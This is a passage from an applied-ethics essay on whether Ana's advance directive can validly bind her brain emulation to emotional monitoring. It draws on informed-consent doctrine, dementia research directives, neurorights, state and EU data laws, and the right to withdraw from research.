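Nobody thinks a man's consent to a hernia repair is invalid because he has never had surgery. He has been in pain before, his surgeon can tell him how often things go wrong, his neighbour had the same operation last year, and he will wake up with the same values. Ana has no complication rates to consult and no neighbour who has been through it, but that is mostly a shortage of evidence, which would ease once a few thousand emulations had lived with monitoring and could describe it to the next signer. Paul would still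 say that Ana can't decide from their reports whether to become an emulation. But whether to accept monitoring seems a more ordinary question, and she could sensibly be guided by how other emulations had found it, as the man is by his neighbour's experience.

The two questions are partly connected. A faithful emulation would start with Ana's values, but living as an emulation could change them in ways that no rehearsal before the scan could show her. She might care little about privacy while she can hide her moods, but care a great deal once a company's computer holds all of them.

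Jacobs distinguishes two purposes of informed consent. One is to authorize what would otherwise be a trespass, which a patient can do without being able to imagine the result, much as people validly agree to marry. The other is to help patients choose what suits their own values, which Jacobs thinks is impossible when the choice might transform them. This seems about right for Ana. If she were well prepared, she could authorize a monitor to start. But if she later complains, no one can reply that she had already worked out that monitoring was right for her, because she was in no position to do that.

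*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* is more optimistic. It argues that patients who suffer deeply know they want to escape their present condition, and that they can consent to a transformative treatment because they understand what it is for, even if they can't imagine it. Ana understands what monitoring is for. Her wish to escape death is a reason to accept the scan but not, by itself, the monitor. The paper limits its conclusion to treatments whose benefits are known to outweigh their risks, and it relies on trials in highly controlled settings, whereas there have been no trials of emulation.

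### Consent to research that nobody has planned

Medicine already accepts consent to some things no one can describe yet. A biobank keeps blood, tissue and medical data for studies that researchers may not design for decades. Under US regulations, donors can give broad consent to these future studies instead of agreeing to each one. The form must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover the studies that follow. It must also list who might carry them out and for how long, which can be indefinitely. Unless researchers will give donors the details of each study, the form must include a warning that donors won't hear about particular studies and might have refused some of them.

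Oversight makes up for the missing detail. A review board has to check that later research falls within the scope of the consent and that privacy protections are adequate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*. Without such limits, the donor has given blanket consent, which *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* defines as permission for all types of research with no need to ask again. Everyone interviewed for that study said that Malaysian biobanks used broad consent, but several seemed to be describing blanket consent.

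Ana's directive limits the monitor to emotional states but names no one to decide what counts as one. Suppose an update lets the software detect sexual attraction. A review board could rule on whether her consent covered that. Without a board, the monitor would decide for itself.

Even with a board, broad consent is a poor model for the monitoring itself. The US regulations confine it to storing and reusing information and samples, and a stored blood sample can't feel what is done to it. Broad consent would suit a request to keep Ana's old readings for research. Monitoring her in real time is more like an experiment on a participant, for which researchers normally need consent to the particular study.

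Donors are also more likely to agree to broad consent than to understand it. Richter, Borzikowsky and colleagues (2020), in *Secondary research use of personal medical data*, gave 5,258 Dutch patients a brochure and a sample consent form, then tested them. While 77 percent understood that they could withdraw, only 59 percent understood the rules on use by outside researchers, and 54 percent understood the scientific scope of the consent. Of the 3,708 who had also given their views on research use earlier in the survey, 92 percent were willing to sign. The form was hypothetical, so they were not committing to anything. Most respondents were highly educated, so other donors might understand less. In an earlier German survey with similar documents, only 46 percent understood the scope.

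The forms are partly to blame. In *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms*, Anek, Dukaew and colleagues (2026) examined 54 forms from international trials with a site in Chiang Mai, Thailand. They report that 35 forms left out or only partly explained what broad consent means, and that the explanation took up an average of 0.6 percent of the text. In *A blank check or a global public good?*, some members of Colombian ethics committees suspected that researchers might deliberately exploit poor understanding to get consent for a wide range of future uses.

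Consent to a single, fully described trial has similar problems. *An effective multisource informed consent procedure for research and clinical practice* cites a review in which participants in half of 30 studies did not clearly understand the trial's purpose. It would be unfair to hold Ana to a standard that ordinary patients fail, but her form should at least make its scope clear. Scope was among the things the Dutch patients most often misunderstood.

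### Research on people with dementia

Advance research directives are a closer parallel, because the signer will be awake when the research happens. People with early dementia use them to agree to take part in studies after they have lost capacity. Heinrichs (2021), in *Advance research directives*, borrows a distinction between token and type disclosure. Token disclosure covers the details of a specific study, while type disclosure covers only the general aims, methods, risks and burdens of a kind of study. Someone who signs years ahead can receive only type disclosure, but the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics, normally requires token disclosure.

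Swiss law has provided for these directives since 2011. Germany made them an extra safeguard in a 2016 amendment. Researchers there may include people who can't consent in drug research that won't benefit them only if those people explicitly agreed beforehand. The Declaration allows this kind of research only if it carries minimal risk and burden, is meant to help others with the same condition, and can't be done with people who are able to consent.

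Heinrichs thinks type disclosure can be enough in the right setting, since participants have to understand how the research will affect them but not every detail of it. In that setting, the family doctor would raise the subject early, discuss it repeatedly and keep notes. Signers would also meet a representative of the researchers, because people give consent to particular parties and may trust one institution but not another. During the study, staff would treat severe discomfort as dissent, and an independent trustee could watch for it. Ana could copy most of this by meeting her monitor several times and recording what they discussed. But nobody could have explained to her how the monitoring would affect her, which Heinrichs says participants must understand.

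Rebecca Dresser's doubt about whether signers can foresee life with dementia applies to research directives too. Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015), in *Beyond competence*, reply that we accept people's decisions about the future whether or not they foresee it accurately. A young man who gets a tattoo doesn't know whether he will like it at 65, but the decision is still his. That is true, but he can have the tattoo removed if he comes to regret it, whereas an override clause prevents the signer from later revoking consent.

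Jongsma and van de Vathorst distinguish risk from burden. People can judge a risk in advance from abstract information, and if that information was accurate, their willingness to take the risk should last. They have to experience a burden to judge it, so it may turn out heavier than they expected. Jongsma and van de Vathorst would stop a procedure if a participant with dementia objected more than anticipated, though they would allow researchers to try again later. Ana might reasonably have accepted the risk of a leak, given decent information about the security. The humiliation her emulation complains of is a burden, so her signature is much weaker evidence that she was willing to bear it.

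Potential signers have noticed this difficulty themselves. In *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals with mild cognitive impairment*, Gieselmann, Gather and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people with mild cognitive impairment and six relatives in Frankfurt. Most liked the idea of these directives, often because they wanted to help others, but none had heard of them before the study and many found them hard to understand. One woman with the condition didn't want to say anything in advance that she couldn't stand by later. A relative thought that "you have to experience it first" before judging. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the interviews were about blood tests and questionnaires, which are much easier to imagine than emulation.

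### Signing while dying

Even a fully informed signer might have had no real choice. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) argues that hospitals should be able to offer terminal patients a lethal form of brain preservation, in the hope that someone will later emulate them. Hayworth expects some people to accept even if the chance of success is slim, "especially terminally ill patients whose only alternative is oblivion". People in that position may accept any terms attached to the offer.

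Having only one acceptable option doesn't make consent involuntary. A woman with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, and her consent is still valid. It would be different if the surgeon refused to operate unless she let him publish her diary. She might agree, but he would be using her desperation to get something the operation doesn't need. A scanning company that requires monitoring could be like either surgeon, depending on what the monitoring is for.

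Some monitoring may be part of the procedure. In a short story that Hayworth uses to make his case, specialists in 2098 read the mind of a man's emulation as it wakes. When he can't remember who he is and starts to panic, they see the fault and correct it. A company could reasonably refuse to start an emulation without something like this, just as an anaesthetist would refuse to work without a heart monitor. But the specialists keep reading his mind through weeks of rehabilitation, and they can tell when he is lying about how something feels. A dying person could easily agree to monitoring during startup and then be monitored in this way too.

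A company might have a serious reason for insisting on longer monitoring, because it doesn't want to run a mind that could be in agony without anyone knowing. But that reason comes from the company's duty to the emulation, and would apply even if Ana had never signed. The company shouldn't describe the longer monitoring as her free choice.

The simplest protection is to ask for consent to the scan and to the monitoring separately. Ana would consent to the scan and whatever readings the start-up needs, then decide about further monitoring knowing that the scan would go ahead either way. Washington State similarly bars hospitals from making a psychiatric directive a condition of care. Federal research regulations require researchers to minimize coercion and undue influence, and ban consent forms that make participants waive their legal rights. Ana's consent is less suspect than most because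 she asked for the monitoring and chose a monitor with no stake in the company. If a signer had instead learned of the monitoring from page nine of the scanning contract, the signature would be very weak evidence of free consent.

### Engineered consent

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively warn that informed consent may fail to protect digital minds, even those as capable as a human adult. They hold that nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent if it can give it, but they see at least two ways this protection could fail. Someone could engineer the consent, or, if there were a market for compliance, an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass.

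Engineering an emulation's consent could be as crude as editing the emulation until it stopped objecting. Selection is harder to spot because it doesn't require altering anyone. Suppose a company scans 100 people and asks their emulations to accept the deepest form of monitoring, which reads thoughts and memories. Ninety-five refuse and five agree. The company then runs 1,000 instances of each one that agreed. It can truthfully report that 98 percent of its emulations consent, and all of those that consent may be sincere. The company could get a similar result without running extra instances by scanning only people who had already signed an override clause.

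A compliant emulation may still have consented, since some people don't mind being watched. But a high rate of agreement is no evidence that the monitoring is acceptable, and if a company reports five refusals in a hundred, those five could deserve more attention than all the rest. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to have been made. Similarly, a monitor should not dismiss signs of severe suffering because an emulation says it is content.

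Ana's emulation knows far more than she did about being monitored, but her consent before the scan is harder to fake, because nobody could edit her brain the way an operator can edit a file.

### What Ana could agree to, and what her emulation could add

How much these gaps matter depends on how deeply the monitoring reads the mind. Ana could give fairly specific consent to a distress score. She knew what distress was, and the form could list who would see the score, what level would set off the alarm and what would happen next. She couldn't know how often the alarm would be wrong, but she could set a date for someone to check.

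Ana's consent to readings of emotional states is weaker. She could approve a list of emotions and a named monitor, and a rehearsal with her own recordings would have helped. But she couldn't judge how it would feel to live with the readings, so her consent is a reasonable basis for starting them but a poor one for continuing them indefinitely. She couldn't list the thoughts and memories to be read, because the emulation hadn't had most of those thoughts yet. General permission to read them would be close to blanket consent. She could have agreed to something narrower, such as a search for the cause of an alarm while the emulation couldn't communicate.

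Her emulation could learn some of what she didn't know before the scan. Once it was running and able to answer, someone could explain the actual software to it, show it a week of its own readings and ask whether the monitoring should continue. This would be token disclosure, which people with advanced dementia can no longer use. If the emulation agreed, its consent to further monitoring would be based on its own experience. This is consistent with Paul's vampire example. The vampires' approval may not show that they chose well as humans, but they are the right people to ask about how they want to live now.

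The emulation's later agreement couldn't make the earlier readings consensual. If a man reads his sister's diary and she later says she doesn't mind, she has forgiven him, but he still read it without permission. So it would be better to ask the emulation within days than after a year of readings.

The agreement would also have to be credible. The person asking shouldn't work for the operator, and should have tamper-proof records showing whether anyone had edited the emulation. The emulation must not lose computing time or risk deletion for refusing, and its silence shouldn't count as a yes. Ana's emulation has had three months of readings and wants them to end, so it has not confirmed her consent. The only consent to the monitoring is still what Ana was able to give before the scan.

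## Can mental privacy be given up in advance?

Suppose Ana's consent was enough for the monitor to start work. Her override clause goes further and requires the monitor to continue regardless of what the emulation later wants. By signing it, she tried to give up part of the emulation's mental privacy, its control over who learns the contents and states of its mind.

### Consent, waiver and surrender

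People could open a mind to others for a single reading, for a fixed period, or permanently. If Ana's emulation consents to one reading on Tuesday afternoon, the monitor has to ask again before taking another on Wednesday. If it waives its privacy for thirty days, the monitor can take readings without asking each time, but needs fresh permission on the thirty-first. If it surrenders its privacy permanently, nobody ever has to ask again, and it can no longer complain that a reading wrongs it.

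A waiver may or may not be revocable while it lasts. If the householder phones on 10 August to ask for the key back, the neighbour should return it, unless they agreed otherwise.

Ana's directive covers her emotional states but not her thoughts, so she kept some of her mental privacy. But because the directive has no end date and overrides every objection, it is in effect a surrender of privacy over her emotional states.

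### The right to mental privacy

Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, propose four rights for a time when devices can read brains. One is a right to mental privacy, which would protect "any bit or set of brain information about an individual" that a device records and others might share. It would cover even brain activity that people can't consciously control.

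They give two reasons why existing privacy law is not enough. People normally protect their privacy by choosing what to reveal, such as whom to give their phone number, but a brain recording bypasses that choice. Brain data is also hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it, which they call the "inception problem", so the law would have to protect that activity too. In an emulation, the data and the activity are almost the same thing, because the simulated states are both the mind and the data.

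Ienca and Andorno then ask whether the right should be absolute. A relative right can be restricted when this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate purpose, but an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, can never be. They quote the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who would make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy", closed even to courts. They consider mental privacy a relative right. Since brain scans are painless, they see good initial reasons to let a court order one when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime. They are less sure when the scan would in effect force suspects to testify against themselves, and leave that question to public debate. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* likewise argues that European human rights law doesn't forbid all non-consensual brain-reading in criminal justice.

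The discussion so far concerns what others may do to someone who refuses. Whether people can give up the right themselves is a separate question, and even an absolute right might let a volunteer join a brain-scanning study. Wolpe's ban covers only probing people "against their will", and *On Neurorights* likewise describes mental privacy as a right against "unconsented intrusion". Neither wording does much to resolve Ana's case, because a monitor who reads the emulation's shame while it objects acts against its present will but in line with her earlier one.

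### Mill on selling oneself

A right is inalienable if its holder can't give it away. The classic argument that some freedoms are inalienable comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which considers a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill thought others should normally respect people's voluntary choices out of regard for their liberty. But the man gives up all future liberty by selling himself, so regard for his liberty is no reason to enforce the contract. The argument would apply even if his master treated him well and he were content.

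Mill extended the point beyond slavery. He doubted that any contract should be impossible to withdraw from unless it was about money, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements about personal relations or services should bind people only for a limited time. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argued that we trust people to judge their own interests because they judge from experience, and that this trust is misplaced when they make an irrevocable decision before they have that experience, much as Ana did.

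A monitored emulation is much freer than a slave, since it can still work, quarrel and make friends, but it may need privacy to use those freedoms. *Are You Out of Your Mind?* (Levin, 2023) draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need some privacy to make up their minds. The law professor Nita Farahany, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Orwell's Last Fortress of Freedom*, warns that people who know others can read their minds may start to censor their own thoughts. An emulation deciding whether to object would have to do so while the monitor watched its anger rise. At the deepest level of monitoring, the monitor might detect the objection before the emulation had decided to make it. Permanently giving up privacy could therefore weaken the emulation's ability to reconsider that choice, which is what troubled Mill about the slave. This worry is much smaller if the monitor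 sees only an hourly distress score.

If people can give up a right, others may press them to do so, for example by firing workers who refuse. From January 2027, California will ban employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect their neural data. The exceptions described in Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) cover safety and some federal requirements, but not workers' consent. But the state's governor vetoed an outright ban on selling consumers' sensitive personal information, calling it "a step too far", according to Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026).

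### Waiver as a use of the right

A complete ban on waivers would harm some of the people it was meant to protect. Ienca and Andorno describe decoders that could turn the brain activity of people with locked-in syndrome into speech. If nobody could consent to having their brain read, those patients would stay silent, and so would an emulation that had lost the ability to speak.

Farahany defends a broader right, cognitive liberty, which includes both self-determination over one's own brain and protection from interference. On this view, allowing someone access to your mind is one way to exercise the right. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, points out that people read one another's minds all the time, mostly from faces. It would be odd to need inalienable protection against a friend noticing that you are sad.

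This argument is a good defence of single inspections and limited waivers, because the person still has the right afterwards, but it doesn't support surrender, where the person uses the right once to give it up permanently.

Ana gave away feelings that the emulation hadn't had yet, about visits that hadn't happened. A man who tells a journalist about his years of drinking can't make them secret again either, and nobody thinks he had no right to tell. But he knew what he was revealing, and he can turn down the next interview.

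The most defensible position is that people can waive mental privacy for a stated purpose and a limited time, but can't give it up altogether. On this view, Ana could authorize a period of readings in advance, but her open-ended override clause would be invalid even if she and the emulation were certainly the same person and she had understood everything she signed.

### Withdrawing consent under data law

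Legislators wrote the current brain-data laws for living people, and probably none of these laws would cover an emulation. But nearly all of them let people withdraw their consent after agreeing to the use of their data.

Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent at any time, so a promise never to withdraw would be useless to a company that relied on consent. The company's use of the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. The company must tell people about the right to withdraw before they consent, and must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Ontario, by contrast, makes psychiatric directives harder to revoke than to sign.

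Withdrawing consent doesn't always end the use of data, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for it. European law also lets others use health data to protect the vital interests of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent. If the regulation applied to emulations, this ground might permit readings of an emulation that couldn't communicate, even without a directive. The ground would stop applying once the emulation could give or refuse consent itself.

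In the United States, rules on neural data vary by state. Vermont was the fifth state to treat neural data as sensitive, after California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana, according to Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026). Delaware will require opt-in consent for neural data from January 2027, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*.

Colorado has some of the most detailed rules. Under the Code of Colorado Regulations, a company that asks for consent must tell people that they can withdraw it at any time, and how. After a withdrawal, the company must delete the sensitive data within a reasonable time, or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*). California doesn't require consent first, but lets people tell a business at any time to limit its use of their sensitive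 data to what the service needs. According to Spivack and Victory, this right applies only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about them.

Vermont's privacy law, which takes effect in 2028, will require companies to get people's consent to process neural data. The processing must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which they collected the data, so consent will not be a "blank check", as the law firm Cooley puts it. Another firm, Herzog, reports that companies will have to offer an effective way to revoke consent and stop processing the data within 15 days. Delaware's limit on selling sensitive data is stricter. CoastTV's *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware* explains that, even with a consumer's consent, businesses there may sell such data only if the sale is strictly necessary to a service the consumer asked for.

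A second Vermont law, in force since May 2026, comes closest to Ana's problem. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to change one's decision about neurotechnology and to determine "by what means" to change it. The quoted phrase might let Ana decide in advance that revoking her consent would take the agreement of two doctors, or it might let the emulation revoke consent by saying no, whatever Ana had required. A court is unlikely to have to settle which reading is right because, as Cooley points out, the law has no enforcement mechanism.

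Montana is an exception to the general pattern. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) lets people access and delete their neurotechnology data and revoke any consent. They lose these rights if they agree in writing to take part in a clinical research trial and the data is used only for clinical research. The consent form must warn them that they can no longer inspect the data or have it destroyed, but it doesn't have to warn them that they can no longer revoke consent. Government bodies may also search a consumer neurotechnology database without a warrant if the person "previously waived" their privacy in the information. Someone who signed a general waiver so that a welfare monitor could take readings might therefore open the same readings to the police.

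This is hard to reconcile with the legislature's own findings that users can't choose which neural information they disclose and are unlikely to understand how much others could decode from it, now or later. Those findings are a reason to protect the right to revoke, especially in long research projects. The law may also apply more narrowly than its title suggests, since it still defines the organisations it covers by whether they sell genetic tests or handle genetic data.

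### Girardi v. Emotiv

The best-known court decision on brain data comes from Chile. In 2021 the country amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, who had proposed the change as a senator, later took the American company Emotiv to court over its Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity. According to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling*, he complained that Emotiv had not obtained informed consent, did not let users have their data deleted, and did not take proper care of the data.

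According to BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023), Emotiv replied that users sign consent forms and that it would anonymise the data before any research. Girardi said he "never gave Emotiv permission to use mine in that way". A lower court rejected his claim, but in August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the company to erase his data, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.

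The ruling shows that a signed form may not be enough to let a company keep someone's brain data. It is weaker evidence about waivers made in advance. Girardi had never asked Emotiv to ignore his later objections, so the judges didn't have to decide whether he could. It is also unclear whether the new constitutional protection affected the outcome. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that some commentators think ordinary privacy and data-protection law could have supported much of the result.

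### Inspection compared with treatment

Ana's directive borrows its form from psychiatry, where treatment normally has a point at which it should stop. P's team would give him medication to restore his capacity, and he would then decide what happened next. Monitoring has no such stopping point. A month of calm readings suggests that the emulation was all right that month, but the suffering Ana feared could begin the next, and a bad reading is a reason to continue monitoring.

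If the only purpose of monitoring is to find out how an emulation feels until it can say so itself, monitoring has a natural end, much as P's treatment ends when he recovers. But Ana also feared that the emulation might learn to hide its suffering, and no recovery would rule that out.

In some ways monitoring is easier to justify than treatment. Nobody has to restrain or confine the emulation, and reading its states needn't alter them, whereas P's drugs may have side effects that outlast the episode. Most people would probably choose a day of monitoring over a day of forced medication.

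Others keep what they learn from monitoring even after it stops. A monitor who saw the emulation's shame at its brother's visit will still know about it. P can't get back the weeks he spent on a ward, but his stay there has ended, while the monitor's knowledge can still affect how people treat the emulation or its brother years later.

This makes it hard for the person to judge the intervention afterwards, which is one of the conditions under which an earlier decision has most authority. While monitoring is continuous, there is no later point from which to judge it. Even if the readings stop, the emulation has less evidence than P, who can see whether he still has his car and his furniture. If the alarm never sounded, the emulation can weigh the humiliation only against the reassurance, which may have mattered more to Ana than it does to the emulation. The emulation may also have held back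 some feelings for so long that it no longer knows how it would live unobserved.

### Expiry dates and deletion

An expiry date would at least give the emulation time without monitoring to reconsider its consent. The readings could stop on a fixed day, and the emulation could live without them for a week or two before deciding whether to resume them. They should stay off until it has decided. Otherwise the monitor could see how the emulation felt about each argument for continuing, and choose its arguments accordingly.

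The Code of Colorado Regulations' *Refreshing Consent* requires a company to ask for consent again before it continues to process the sensitive data of someone who has not dealt with the company for 24 months. This rule would be little help to an emulation running on a company's computer. The emulation would probably be in contact with the company every day, so the 24 months would never begin. A directive should instead expire on a set date, however much contact there has been.

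Keeping gaps in the readings short reduces the risk that the emulation will start to suffer unnoticed, but can't remove it. If the emulation can't communicate when the date arrives, the original reason for monitoring still applies, and another short period of monitoring would be easier to defend than a permanent waiver.

If the monitor erases its records, a later owner of the company can't browse through them. But one deletion rule for ordinary data, the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Right to Deletion*, exempts archives and backups and lets companies de-identify data instead of erasing it. De-identification may not work well for brain data. Ienca and Andorno report that researchers have identified people from electrical recordings of their brains, much as they would from fingerprints.

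Emotiv could erase Girardi's recordings without doing anything to Girardi, but the operator of an emulation can't erase the states it is running without erasing the emulation. The operator can erase old logs of those states, and would need to, because anyone with the logs and the monitor's software could reproduce the deleted readings. Nobody can delete what the monitor remembers or undo decisions that people have already made because of it, though a monitor who has seen only a distress score will have much less to remember.

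If the records are erased too soon, though, the emulation can't check whether the monitor did its job. It might want to know how many alarms were false, or whether anyone read more than Ana allowed. The monitor should give it a copy of the records and time to complain before erasing them. The record of who agreed to what can stay, because it doesn't reveal how the emulation felt. Delaware similarly requires businesses to keep proof of consent to a sale for five years.

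## When does the emulation's refusal revoke the consent?

An expiry date would eventually release Ana's emulation from the readings, but the emulation wants them to stop now. Ana's directive tells the monitor to ignore every objection, and no defensible override clause can go that far. A narrower clause would let the monitor disregard a refusal only if the emulation lacks decision-making capacity at the time. The effect of a refusal would then depend on the emulation's condition and on who controls the computer it runs on.

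### A calm refusal

Suppose the emulation asks to meet the monitor and correctly explains what the software reads and who sees the results. It accepts that nobody may notice if something goes wrong with it next month, but it would rather take that risk than have a stranger follow its moods. This refusal revokes the consent, and the monitor should stop the readings the same day.

The emulation can refuse monitoring whether or not it is Ana, because Ana could withdraw her own consent and had no power to bind anyone else. It doesn't need a good reason. *To Die, To Sleep No More* (Dent, 2026) cites an English case in which a man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his leg. He accepted that he might die, and the court found that he had the capacity to refuse. An emulation that accepts some danger for the sake of privacy is making a less startling choice than his.

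The monitor may ask the emulation why it refuses. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, see nothing wrong with asking people why they are leaving a study, but they warn that persuasion can turn into bullying when one side has more knowledge and status. A monitor who has spent three months reading the emulation's emotions also knows which arguments will frighten it. The monitor could fairly ask once and offer an hourly distress score instead.

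The monitor might also want a final reading to make sure that nothing is wrong. *The right to withdraw*, an article for people who oversee research, raises a similar question about asking participants who withdraw to take final tests for their own good. Marjorie Speers, the head of an accrediting body, told its reporter that US regulations don't fully settle the matter. Asking the emulation for a final reading seems harmless as long as it can refuse that too.

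### Giving up the right to withdraw

Someone who wanted the monitoring to continue could reply that Ana gave up the right to withdraw when she signed. Codes of research ethics almost always let participants leave a study at any time, and philosophers disagree about whether people can give up this right in advance.

In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Chwang (2008) argues that research volunteers can sometimes give up their right to withdraw. He imagines a safe study in which volunteers take an expensive drug and then wear a clip on one finger for five minutes while a researcher measures the oxygen in their blood. The researcher needs every result and will run the study only if everyone agrees not to withdraw. Chwang thinks that the volunteers may make this agreement and that it isn't wrong to hold them to it.

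Chwang's main argument is that people can use their rights by trading them away. A man with a right to sleep late on Saturdays can give it up by agreeing to help at a soup kitchen, and forbidding this for his own good takes away one of his choices. Chwang accepts that a study might go too far if it lasted its subjects' whole lives and severely restricted what they could do, because joining would be like becoming a slave. But most studies restrict only a few freedoms, and only for a limited time.

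Ana's directive restricts little of what the emulation can do, but it never ends. Chwang mentions a closer parallel in a footnote but doesn't assess it. Monique Spillman and Robert Sade want people who receive animal organs in trials to give up the right to withdraw from lifelong surveillance, and they compare this to a Ulysses contract. Doctors monitor these patients partly because an animal virus could spread from them to other people, a risk that Ana's emulation doesn't pose.

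CU Anschutz's *Should Participants in Clinical Trials Be Able to Withdraw from Passive Follow-Up?* (2021) summarises a related argument by Warren Capell, Matthew Wynia and their co-authors, who think researchers may make passive follow-up mandatory if they tell participants beforehand. In passive follow-up, researchers find out what happens to participants from sources such as medical records, without treating them or calling them in. Like welfare monitoring, it requires nothing of the person. But researchers need complete results to show whether a treatment is safe, and a hospital record of a stroke reveals much less about someone than a log of their shame. For an emulation, the closest equivalent to the hospital record would be the operator's record of crashes and repairs.

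McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that participants can't give away their right to withdraw. In a note, he considers people who have already completed a survey and seem to have no further interest to protect. He suggests that they may have come to object morally to the study and not want to be complicit in it. An emulation could object on similar grounds if it didn't mind the readings themselves but discovered that the operator was using them to train software that predicts which emulations will complain.

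Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether people can ever waive the right to withdraw, but they give several reasons for institutions to guarantee it in general. Researchers know more about a study than participants do, and participants may find it more burdensome than they could have foreseen. Researchers can also protect a study against withdrawals by recruiting extra people, but participants have no comparable protection against a bad experience. Ana's emulation is worse off than most participants in all these respects, because the monitor knows how the emulation feels as well as how the software works, and nobody had experienced the burden Ana agreed to.

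They also appeal to public trust and to bodily integrity. They limit bodily integrity to flesh and bone, so it wouldn't cover information about a body. That limit is hard to apply to an emulation, whose mind and simulated body are both data.

Schaefer and Wertheimer find a waiver most acceptable when volunteers have finished their treatment and only have to complete three questionnaires over the following year. The volunteers would pay a deposit and lose it if they stopped. Filling in a questionnaire is familiar and carries little risk, whereas continuous emotional monitoring is unfamiliar and prolonged. Schaefer and Wertheimer also point out that a right people can waive may protect no one, since researchers could require everyone to waive it. A scanning company could also require this of everyone it scans.

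Much of this dispute is about remedies, because American courts don't ordinarily force people to keep their promises. A volunteer who breaks the agreement can take off the clip and go home, but the emulation can't end the monitoring itself, so enforcing a waiver against it would mean continuing to read its mind. If the monitor could claim only compensation, it is hard to see what loss that would cover.

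Chwang's argument is much stronger for a waiver that the emulation makes itself. After a month of readings, it might agree to thirty more days without the option of stopping, perhaps because it expects to lose its nerve. It would know from experience what it was agreeing to, which Ana couldn't, and the waiver would expire after the thirty days. Ana's signature, by contrast, doesn't stop a competent emulation from revoking her consent.

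### A refusal in severe distress

Now suppose the emulation is screaming and begging someone to "make it stop", but can't explain whether it means the readings or something else. Distress doesn't automatically remove capacity. A woman in labour, for example, can still make decisions about pain relief. If an emulation can answer questions and explain its choice despite its distress, its refusal should count as much as a calm one. An emulation that can't may be in the condition Ana feared when she signed.

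The monitor still shouldn't dismiss the screams as a symptom. The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out after the trial of Nazi doctors, lets participants end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to them. This rule protects people when they are in extreme distress. Chwang quotes it and accepts that his view would sometimes let people waive the right to withdraw even in that state. This is much harder to accept than the five minutes with a clip.

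A refusal of this kind should suspend the consent to emotional readings. The monitor would stop tracking individual emotions and keep only the distress score, which Ana had been able to consent to fairly specifically. Meanwhile, the operator would look for the cause. If the emulation grew calmer within an hour, the readings may have been part of the problem. As soon as it could hold a conversation, someone would ask it again. It might say that it had been talking about a pain in its virtual leg and didn't mind the readings. If it repeated the refusal, that would revoke the consent.

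The suspension needs a time limit. Otherwise, an emulation that never fully calmed down could be monitored through a distress score for years without anyone trying to find out what it wanted.

### A refusal after a fault or an edit

A fault can leave an emulation calm and articulate but badly wrong about its situation. After a botched memory repair, for example, Ana's emulation might believe that it is a healthy woman in a hospital bed and that a stranger is spying on it. It would refuse the monitoring because it didn't know that it was an emulation or why anyone would want to check on it.

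An edit may be harder to notice. Suppose an operator has removed the emulation's ability to worry about itself. It can still explain the monitoring, but it sees no point in it because it can't imagine anything bad happening. In a similar example from Standing and Lawlor, Ulysses is on an automated ship and could pass a capacity test while the Sirens' song controlled what he wanted.

If a fault or edit explains the refusal, Ana's consent should stand until someone has repaired the damage and asked the emulation again. A tamper-proof record of changes would help show whether a fault or edit was responsible. If the emulation first objected in March and the operator edited it in April, the edit can't have caused the objection. Nobody has such a precise record of when P's judgement changed at the start of a manic episode.

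The monitor should have to identify a particular change in the emulation and explain how it produced the objection. Otherwise, an operator could call any unwelcome opinion a fault. A glitch in the emulation's virtual hand, for example, would not explain its views on privacy. An edit the emulation chose for itself, perhaps to become less anxious, is more like successful therapy, so a refusal that results from it should normally count.

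The edited emulation's satisfaction with its new outlook is weak evidence that the edit did no harm. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people who change their motives may not want to reverse the change, because they would judge it by their new motives. They suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it.

An edit that can invalidate an emulation's refusal can also invalidate its agreement, so a monitor who examines the record only after a refusal will miss any edits that led the emulation to agree.

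### The circularity

When distress, a fault or an edit casts doubt on the refusal, someone has to assess the emulation's capacity. Even the narrower override clause then leads to a circle:

1. The monitor may disregard the refusal only if the emulation lacks capacity.
2. Someone therefore has to assess its capacity before the monitor disregards the refusal.
3. A damaged emulation may still talk convincingly, so the best evidence of its capacity may be in its neural states.
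4. The emulation refuses to let anyone read those states.
5. If it has capacity, the refusal is valid, and nobody may take the reading that would confirm this.
6. If it lacks capacity, the monitor may take the reading, but may not be able to establish the lack of capacity without it.

The monitor would then have to do what the emulation refuses in order to find out whether it may refuse.

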